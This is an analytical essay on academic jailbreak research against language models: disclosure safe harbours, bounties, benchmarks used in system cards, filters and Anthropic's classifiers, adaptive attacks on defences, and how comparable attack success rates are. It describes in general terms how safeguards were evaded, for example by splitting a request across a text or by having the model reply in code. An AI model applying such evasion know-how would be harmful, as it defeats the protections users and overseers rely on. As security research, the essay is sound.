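Researchers' accounts are still at risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company looks for accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help with biology or hacking. OpenAI may monitor these accounts more closely, restrict them or ban them. An academic who tests a new attack in those areas will look a lot like the people the company is trying to catch.

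### Asking for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research. In the technical part, they would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts closed by mistake.

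Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period. A company would no longer be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their existing policies. Those policies also protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access, and did not cover jailbreaks.

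Longpre and colleagues say the legal protection would depend on what a person had done, so anyone who misused a model would lose it, including criminals who claimed to be researchers. This works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to make that decision long before a court looks at the person's conduct. They suggest letting universities and other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

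ARVA, a group that works on AI vulnerabilities, supported an open letter asking companies to adopt a safe harbor for AI researchers. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The academics clearly changed a developer's policy on research, but the change didn't make any model harder to jailbreak.

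A second proposal, in 2025, dealt with what happens to a report once someone has made it. According to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, the proposal came from the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. More than 30 researchers backed it, according to Fast Feed's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. They complained that people posted jailbreaks on social media or told only one company, and they wanted a standard format for reports. Telling only one company is a problem when attacks transfer to other companies' models, as GCG's strings did.

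In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but adopting them is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Anthropic told researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, although it said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to agree on the timing.

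### Paying for jailbreaks

Bounties avoid some of these problems because the company invites the attack. OpenAI began offering one in April 2023, with a set payment for each vulnerability (Pringle, 2023). Bounties specifically for jailbreaks came later and mostly pay for universal ones.

Anthropic began with an invitation-only programme, then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also ran a public challenge with eight levels, which drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak.

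OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a top prize of $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to five questions about biological risks. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement specifically rules out those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Many of the successes in the early papers would have earned nothing under that rule, because the requests were for information anyone could look up.

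In the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to report jailbreaks that got hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5, and published a draft scale for grading their severity. A jailbreak gets the lowest grade if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. Otherwise the grade also depends on how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The score for that last measure ranges from zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to the maximum for a public one. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

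Treating a public attack as more dangerous is reasonable, but it means that publishing a paper can raise the severity of the attack it describes. The researcher's interest in publishing therefore conflicts with the company's interest in keeping the severity low.

These programmes may not appeal much to academics. The top prizes go to people who can reliably break one product, while a paper usually has to explain something or compare several models. A student might also win $50,000 but be unable to publish the work, depending on what the non-disclosure agreement covers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research credits fit academic work better.

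### What developers took from the papers

There is plenty of evidence that developers knew about academic jailbreaks. The harder question is whether the papers changed what they did.

Citations are a poor guide to whether developers used a paper's findings, because a company can cite a paper without acting on it or use an idea without citing anyone. None of the 13 references in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is about jailbreaks. The list also omits CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI used for some of the card's most important jailbreak results.

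Those results include a measurement very similar to the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues had proposed the year before. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and checked whether it made the model worse at CyberGym. When blocking was turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a tax of less than 1%. OpenAI may have got the idea from the paper or thought of it independently, as it is a fairly natural thing to check.

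In 2025, OpenAI tested two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on StrongREJECT, which it described as an academic jailbreak benchmark. It reported in the models' system card that 97% of o3's responses and 96% of o4-mini's were not unsafe.

Anthropic used StrongREJECT too, in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and cited Souly and colleagues. A version of Claude without safety training wrote jailbreaks for each request using several techniques. At least one jailbreak worked on 18.2% of the requests for Opus 4, 6.7% for Sonnet 4 and 31.9% for the older Sonnet 3.7. These percentages match 57, 21 and 100 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, so Anthropic seems to have used the whole list. When the models could reason for longer before answering, the rates fell to 2.2%, 2.2% and 10.2%.

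OpenAI reported the share of responses that were not unsafe, and Anthropic reported success rates. Neither reported the score from 0 to 1 that Souly and colleagues had designed to expose empty jailbreaks. Both companies had clearly adopted the benchmark as a test, but they may not have adopted its main contribution, the grading method.

OpenAI kept using StrongREJECT to test GPT-5 (SC Media, *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*) and GPT-5.2. It stopped in March 2026, explaining in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it had replaced the benchmark with a harder test based on its own red teaming, in which the attacker can adapt throughout a conversation.

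| Model | Date of system card | Jailbreak test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | StrongREJECT and prompts from human red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | StrongREJECT |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | StrongREJECT |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | StrongREJECT |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Conversations based on red teaming |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Conversations based on internal red teaming |
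| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Prompts written by attacker models, and conversations based on internal red teaming |

Developers had good reasons to move on to harder tests. A model that already scores 97% has little room to improve, and a high score on old attacks does not mean it will resist new ones. GPT-5 did about as well on StrongREJECT as o3, yet several groups of outside researchers soon reported that they had jailbroken it. Anthropic had warned in its May 2025 card that its results covered only the jailbreaks it had tested. By February 2026 it too had introduced harder tests of its safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

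At least two major developers used an academic benchmark as a release test, and OpenAI did so for about a year or more. It is less clear whether the results affected any release. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a StrongREJECT score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, well below o3's 0.97. OpenAI released the model anyway, so any minimum score it had set was no higher than 0.878. The choices of two companies are also weak evidence of what Google, Meta or Microsoft did.

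### Training and repairs

Developers train their models against jailbreaks, but the attacks they describe are mostly their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits new training methods with much of the model's improved resistance. OpenAI's attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts for a fixed set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to test whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

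GPT-Red looks like a descendant of PAIR, in which one model attacks another, combined with the kind of training that Mazeika and colleagues tried with GCG. But before any of those papers came out, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on the results of people's attempts to get around its refusals. It could have developed GPT-Red from that work without academic help.

The best evidence of influence would be a product change that came soon after a report and matched it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has several examples, but none started with an academic paper. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the Institute reported. Four private red-teaming organisations did similar work for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

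For academic papers, the evidence is more circumstantial. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected worked much less well on GPT-3.5 by November 2023, probably because OpenAI had added a safeguard against them. But those prompts were widely shared on Reddit and Discord, and OpenAI could have found them there or in its own records of what users typed.

Some closed models became resistant to the strings published in the GCG paper soon after it appeared. Hardly anyone would have typed those strings before then, because they were computer-generated gibberish, and Zou and colleagues had warned the companies in advance. The warning or the paper probably prompted the change, which may have been only a filter.

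Three years later, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, still wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with this kind of attack. Willison thought the company's safeguard classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, looked relevant. The connection is plausible, but it is a reader's guess and does not establish that GCG led to the classifiers.

### Would developers have found the flaws anyway?

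Developers now have far more resources for this work than any university. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a high-end graphics processor, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak from the search initially got the model to solve 10% of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

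GPT-5.6's outside testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A university team with an ordinary account sees only an answer or a refusal. It is hard to believe that such a team would often find something that all these people had missed and would have kept missing.

The internal search still missed some jailbreaks. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders attack a model, but a weaker one for academic papers, because the institute had privileged access and reported its findings directly to OpenAI.

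The case for the papers is stronger for 2023. GPT-4 had been public for months when Yong and colleagues found how weak its safeguards were in languages such as Zulu. OpenAI had either missed this or not fixed it. But two other groups reported similar results at around the same time, so the flaw cannot have been very hard to find. If Yong and colleagues had worked on something else, OpenAI would probably have heard about the flaw within weeks, though still from outside researchers.

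Role-play jailbreaks are weaker evidence that the papers made a difference, because hobbyists were using them before academics studied them, and Anthropic had already trained Claude to resist them by the time Wei and colleagues tested it. GCG is stronger evidence, because earlier attempts to automate attacks on chat models had mostly failed. A company might have made the same breakthrough, but there is no particular reason to think one was about to.

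The two explanations also overlap, because professional model testers read the academic literature and some of them wrote it. In June 2026, Willison listed Carlini, who worked on GCG, among the people reportedly meeting US officials over Anthropic's models. If an internal team finds a flaw by using a method its members learned from a paper or helped invent, the company's records will show an internal discovery, even though the paper made it possible.

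Dated records would help to distinguish between the explanations. A developer presumably knows when its own testers first found an attack and when an outsider first reported it. An independent auditor could compare the two dates for a few dozen published jailbreaks and release only the totals, without revealing any attack. If the company already knew about most of the jailbreaks when the papers arrived, the papers added little to its knowledge. The auditor would also want to know whether anyone had started work on a fix, because a company may know about a flaw for months and act only once it becomes public.

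Researchers could also measure the effect of reporting with an experiment that doesn't need the company's records. A group with 40 new attacks that work on a closed model could report 20, chosen at random, to the developer, keep the others private, and try all 40 again after the next update. If 15 of the reported attacks but only five of the others have stopped working, the reports probably account for about ten of the repairs. If 15 in each set have stopped working, the reports apparently made no difference.

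The comparison could underestimate the effect of reporting, because a good repair might also stop some of the unreported attacks. Slightly rewording the prompts blocked on GPT-3.5 made them work again, which suggests that this would not always be a large problem. A more serious objection is that the group would deliberately leave known weaknesses open. It could limit the harm by using mild requests and reporting the remaining attacks right after the second test.

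## 2025 and 2026: results on bare models and results on deployed products

When someone sends a message to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, classifiers may check both the message and the reply, and the company may close accounts that look suspicious. An attacker has to get past these safeguards, but many jailbreak papers tested only whether the model would answer.

This is why critics say the papers overclaim. If a paper reports a 90% attack success rate on GPT-4, a reader may conclude that ChatGPT's safeguards fail nine times out of ten, when the experiment mostly measured refusal training.

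### Old attacks and ordinary filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested how much difference filters make. They merged five lists of requests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, removed near-duplicates, and paired each of the remaining 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran ten published attacks against five small open models and two closed ones, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and the November 2024 GPT-4o. They used GPT-4 as the judge.

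They then checked whether six filters would have flagged each prompt or the reply to it. One filter was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which they asked to look for harmful content. The table shows results for five of the attacks on GPT-4o. The last three columns each give the share of attempts in which one filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

| Attack | ASR without a filter | OpenAI's moderation filter missed | Llama Guard missed | o3 missed |
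| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | 41% | 35% | 28% | 2% |
| Rewriting the request inside another task | 76% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Disguising the request as code | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Gradual multi-turn conversation | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

The filter columns include attempts that GPT-4o refused anyway, so they are not success rates. If each filter caught successful and failed PAIR attempts equally often, Llama Guard would cut PAIR's attack success rate from 54% to about 26%, and o3 would cut it to about 2%.

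Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier papers may have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice. "At least one" is a generous standard, because a company has to choose its filter before it knows which attack is coming. Prompt Guard, one of the six filters, caught almost everything but also flagged all of the harmless requests. The evidence for filters comes mainly from o3, which missed no more than 4% of any attack on GPT-4o.

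But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 6% for Llama Guard and 5% for OpenAI's filter. In one case, a filter wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over the last few decades. Xin and colleagues had chosen harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would have their requests wrongly flagged less often. o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took a few hundredths of a second.

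A more serious limitation is that nobody had designed these attacks to get past a filter. Their inventors were trying to get an answer out of a model and had no reason to make the prompt or reply look innocent. The experiment shows that many published attacks would fail against a product with a good filter, but it provides little evidence about how well an attacker who knows about the filter would do.

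### The same attacks on newer models

Models also changed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench. Their paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, is *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. The table shows eight of the models and three of the attacks.

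| Model | Year | Weights | Search guided by word probabilities | Multi-turn conversation | Rewriting inside another task | Average of 13 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | closed | 95% | 70% | 83% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | open | 97% | 68% | 66% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | open | 99% | 70% | 87% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | open | 95% | 65% | 81% | 62% |
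| o1-mini | 2024 | closed | 0% | 53% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | closed | 0% | 73% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | closed | 0% | 25% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | closed | 5% | 36% | 80% | 23% |

Xu and colleagues describe a large gap between older and newer models, and attribute it to better training, more red teaming and several layers of protection. They ran two further experiments to check whether the improvement came from HarmBench being in the newer models' training data, and concluded that it did not.

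I doubt that age is the main difference, though. Qwen3-235B was among the newest models in the survey, and its average was slightly worse than GPT-3.5's. The first attack in the table worked over 90% of the time on all five open models, including one from 2025, and on GPT-3.5, but it failed almost completely on the other four closed models. This attack guides its search using the probabilities a model assigns to words, which a company can withhold from outsiders. Some of the zeros may have occurred because the attack lacked information it needed, or because a hidden filter blocked it.

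The newer closed models were still vulnerable to the other two attacks. A multi-turn attack, which works towards the forbidden request over a conversation, succeeded more than half the time on o1-mini and Qwen2.5-Max. The best attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a second model to rewrite the request as part of a harmless-looking task, and succeeded 80% of the time. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard missed only 3% of this attack's attempts on GPT-4o, so a fairly ordinary filter might have stopped most of the attempts that got past Claude's training.

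Filters were less reliable against attacks spread over a conversation. Xu and colleagues tested five defences on two small open models. The best one, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, stopped most attacks almost completely but reduced the multi-turn attack's success by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other. Llama Guard did about as badly against that attack, although it had caught 96% of attempts when Xin and colleagues used a different multi-turn attack.

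These models are old by the field's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and had a successor by that May. The newest closed model in any of these academic comparisons is OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked it with 30 published methods, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average ASR was 29.5% on GPT-5.1, against 74.5% on GPT-4o and 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

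Six of the 30 attacks, including TAP, never worked on GPT-5.1, while another worked on 94% of the requests. An attacker needs only one good method, so the success rate of the best attack matters more than the average. A model that resists most published attacks may still be easy to break for someone who tries them all. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The best outside evidence about models that recent comes from government testers.

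### Anthropic's classifiers

Xin and colleagues used publicly available filters. Anthropic built its own filters for Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work.

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training uses the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples. The researchers vary these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, then train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the reply as the protected model writes it and can cut it off partway.

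Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and probably closer to 4,700. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

One report did seem to show a successful jailbreak, but the cause was a bug. The system sometimes kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this leak because the classifier had worked.

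The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused an extra 38 of every 10,000 requests in ordinary use and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on the later version. The paper's abstract distinguishes them, but a reader could easily believe that one system had achieved both. In Anthropic's separate public challenge, one team did find a universal jailbreak.

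A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text, so that the first classifier did not detect it. An attacker could also get the model to reply in a kind of code, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply.

Two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 56% and 34%. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

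Their solution was a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. They later put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, which passes on only the roughly 10% of conversations that look suspicious. Paid testers attacked each system with eight forbidden questions. In this table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

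| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find on the oldest system and 100 hours on the second. The difference between those two systems is uncertain, because at the oldest system's rate testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and finding only two could easily be luck. The two-stage version had almost the same rate as the second system in a larger sample, which makes a real improvement more likely.

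The final system adds classifiers that use very little compute and read Claude's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 5 of every 10,000 conversations and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

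Lowering the refusal rate from 38 to 5 in 10,000 without an obvious loss of protection is impressive, and it answers the usual objection that strong filters make a product annoying. But all these figures come from Anthropic, and paid testers are only one kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

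### Attacks designed for the defence

Papers that propose defences can also overclaim. Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, which weren't designed to beat it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to 12 published defences. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of a model that reads it.

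For each defence, the researchers chose whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work. All the automated methods follow the same loop, in which a program proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers also ran a competition for more than 500 human attackers. They introduced no fundamentally new kind of attack, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had worked and not merely scored well.

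Most of the papers that introduced the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence adds an optimised safety instruction to the model's prompt, and two automated attacks beat it 96% and 98% of the time. Against two of the prompt-injection defences, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% under a standard set of attacks to over 95% under the adaptive ones.

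Circuit Breakers, the defence that Rando had named as a worthwhile target, was also among the 12. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, it had cut the success of older attacks by more than 60% in 21 of 26 tests. Most of those attacks predated the defence or were not adapted to it, so the results probably reflect the attacks more than the defence.

The filter results in the study by Xin and colleagues have the same weakness, since none of the ten attacks was adaptive. Still, the results from Nasr and colleagues don't show that every filter is worthless. They tested each defence separately, while a company can combine several and suspend accounts that send thousands of suspicious prompts. They also deliberately gave their attacks plenty of computing power, because they were studying whether each defence could be broken and not how hard it was to break, which matters a great deal for a product.

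### Measuring the effort

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute try to find a universal jailbreak for a product and record how long it takes. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

An expert needed about ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, using an attack that was already public. Getting the same help from another leading model, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

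This is only one team's comparison of two models, and Davies, the team's leader, called the time taken "a pretty rough metric". It also measures how long an attack takes to discover. Copying a known attack is much faster, which is why the first model took only ten minutes. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, then until the company blocks it, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

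The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Times also varied between companies' products, from about 30 minutes to five hours. This helps explain why system cards can make a model look very secure even though people on social media break it within a day, since the card may describe heavily protected topics and the posted jailbreaks may involve less protected ones.

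Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, but the lists of requests that academics use are mostly about other things, such as fraud, hacking and harassment. For many of those requests, the product may have had little protection beyond refusal training, in which case a result from the model alone was close to what a user would have found. This also limits the charge of overclaiming. But the gap between model and product is likely to be largest for the most dangerous requests, where a false impression also matters most.

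More recent evidence suggests that strong protection may be spreading beyond biology. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. That is much longer than the ten minutes Davies had given for topics outside biology, though the model and the task were different. The institute's later results on GPT-5.6 are consistent with this trend.

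The improvement seems to come from work on safeguards rather than from models becoming more intelligent. In the institute's public competition with Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute also warns, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023, that a smarter model may exceed the abilities of the classifier monitoring it.

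A determined group could easily spend seven hours, or seven hundred, on a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the leading models still give governments and companies time to prepare. Other developers will eventually match those models more cheaply, and some will release models with few safeguards or none. On that view, a safeguard can be worth having even if it can be broken, and a paper that breaks one needs to report the time and skill it took along with the success rate.

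### Why the experiments are hard to repeat

Other researchers should be able to check claims like these, but closed products make that difficult. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security published at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls.

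The reviewers found at least one pitfall in every paper, and the papers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. The reviewers also counted likely problems that they could not confirm. Some pitfalls are unavoidable and so are not mistakes, but readers still need to know about them to allow for them.

The most common pitfall was failing to say exactly which model the researchers had tested. A name such as GPT-4o covers several dated versions, so it doesn't identify the exact model. This problem affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, and none of them mentioned it. In 47% of the papers, the researchers also drew conclusions about models they had not tested, for example by assuming that a large commercial model would behave like a small open one.

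Evertz and colleagues tested how much the version matters by giving OpenAI's models a secret key and telling them to protect it, then trying 16 kinds of attack. They made 1,000 attempts on each version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the January 2024 version, so a paper that named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate. On GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.0% for the first version to 0.1% for the next.

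Differences between model versions affect other research too. Evertz and colleagues tried to repeat a study of hate-speech detection that had named its model only as GPT-4. They had to guess which version the study had used, and tested three that were still available. One detected 82% of the hateful posts and another 41%.

A company can also change its screening filters without changing the model's name or telling anyone. Sharma and colleagues reasonably withheld some details of Anthropic's classifiers for security, so outsiders cannot rebuild the system and test it themselves. Even the "bare" GPT-4o in an academic experiment may have had some screening behind its API.

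*Jailbreak Foundry* tested whether published success rates hold up. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper, writes a program to carry out the attack and checks the program against the paper. The system took an average of 28 minutes per attack. They then ran each of the 30 attacks under conditions as close as possible to the original ones and compared the success rates with the published ones.

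On average, the new rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, with a typical difference of about six points. The procedure somewhat favoured agreement, because the agents got another chance to improve an attack that fell more than ten points short of the published rate, but there was no similar step for rates that were too high. Without that second chance, the average difference would probably have been slightly below zero.

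The published numbers mostly seem to describe the experiments accurately. This makes it less likely that researchers invented or badly exaggerated their results, at least in papers that used the two popular benchmarks Fang and colleagues required. It doesn't make the results more relevant to current products. For each paper, Fang and colleagues chose the newest GPT model in the main results. For 16 of the 18 attacks that appeared in 2025, that model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, including several published after OpenAI released GPT-5. Using an old model makes an attack easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also makes a high success rate easier to get.

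The rebuilding worked much better with the original researchers' code, which they had released for 22 of the 30 attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of these twice, once with the code and once from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86% with the code and 67% without it, and for one complicated attack the difference was 49 percentage points. Someone checking that attack from the paper alone might have wrongly concluded that its inventors had exaggerated, because the paper left out important details.

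## 2026: whether attack success rates can be compared and what could replace them

Fang and colleagues found that most published attack success rates (ASRs) can be reproduced by repeating the experiment closely. But two accurate rates may be useless for deciding which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, if the experiments measured different things. In 2026 several groups worked out when ASRs can be compared, and others proposed measures that could replace them.

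### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages mainly because they estimate how likely future patients are to survive. If the trial had instead counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the comparison would not show which treatment was better, however many people took part. More patients survive two years than three under almost any treatment.

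An ASR also estimates the probability that an attack would work on another request of the same kind. If the attack works on 65 of 100 requests, the estimate is 65%. That probability is well defined only once researchers have specified what counts as success, which kinds of request they care about, and what the attacker can do.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft say two ASRs can be compared if they estimate probabilities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity). In clinical trials, comparing two-year with three-year survival would lack conceptual coherence, and a trial that recorded some dead patients as alive would lack measurement validity.

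Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. The attack leaves the request unchanged and collects many answers while varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The paper reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, an open model, compared with 31% for GCG, Zou and colleagues' automated white-box attack. The new attack generated 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one answer per request. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, and the 31% estimates how often a single answer does.

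Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would let GCG succeed with any of 392 of the 500 strings it produces during its search. The two attacks would still have had very different resources, because GCG can test hundreds of thousands of candidate strings on the model before it requests an answer. The comparison was unfair to GCG if attacks should be allowed equal numbers of answers, but it may have favored GCG if they should be allowed equal computation. The published numbers don't show which attack is more effective.

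### Trying again

Suppose each try works with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, the result is about 60% with 90 tries, the most PAIR could make for each request in its main experiment. With 392 tries, it is 98%.

Researchers can't reliably use this formula to convert everyone's results to the same number of tries, because requests differ in difficulty. For example, two models could each answer 1% of forbidden requests on a single try. If one has a 1% chance of answering any request on each try, 90 tries raise its ASR to about 60%. If the other always answers one particular request in 100 and never answers the rest, its ASR stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Readers can't distinguish these models from a paper that reports only the single-try rate.

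Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated part of the 2023 experiment on Llama 2, with 100 requests and 49 answers at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But as the answers became more random, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Small chances add up over 49 tries, so the ASR for the best of 49 answers rose. The 2023 paper had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but much of the effect came from combining those settings with repeated tries.

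A simple control would be to ask the unaltered question as many times as the attack is tried. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but asked the unaltered questions only once, and Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues asked that model the same 160 questions 50 times each, with the randomness set very high, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%.

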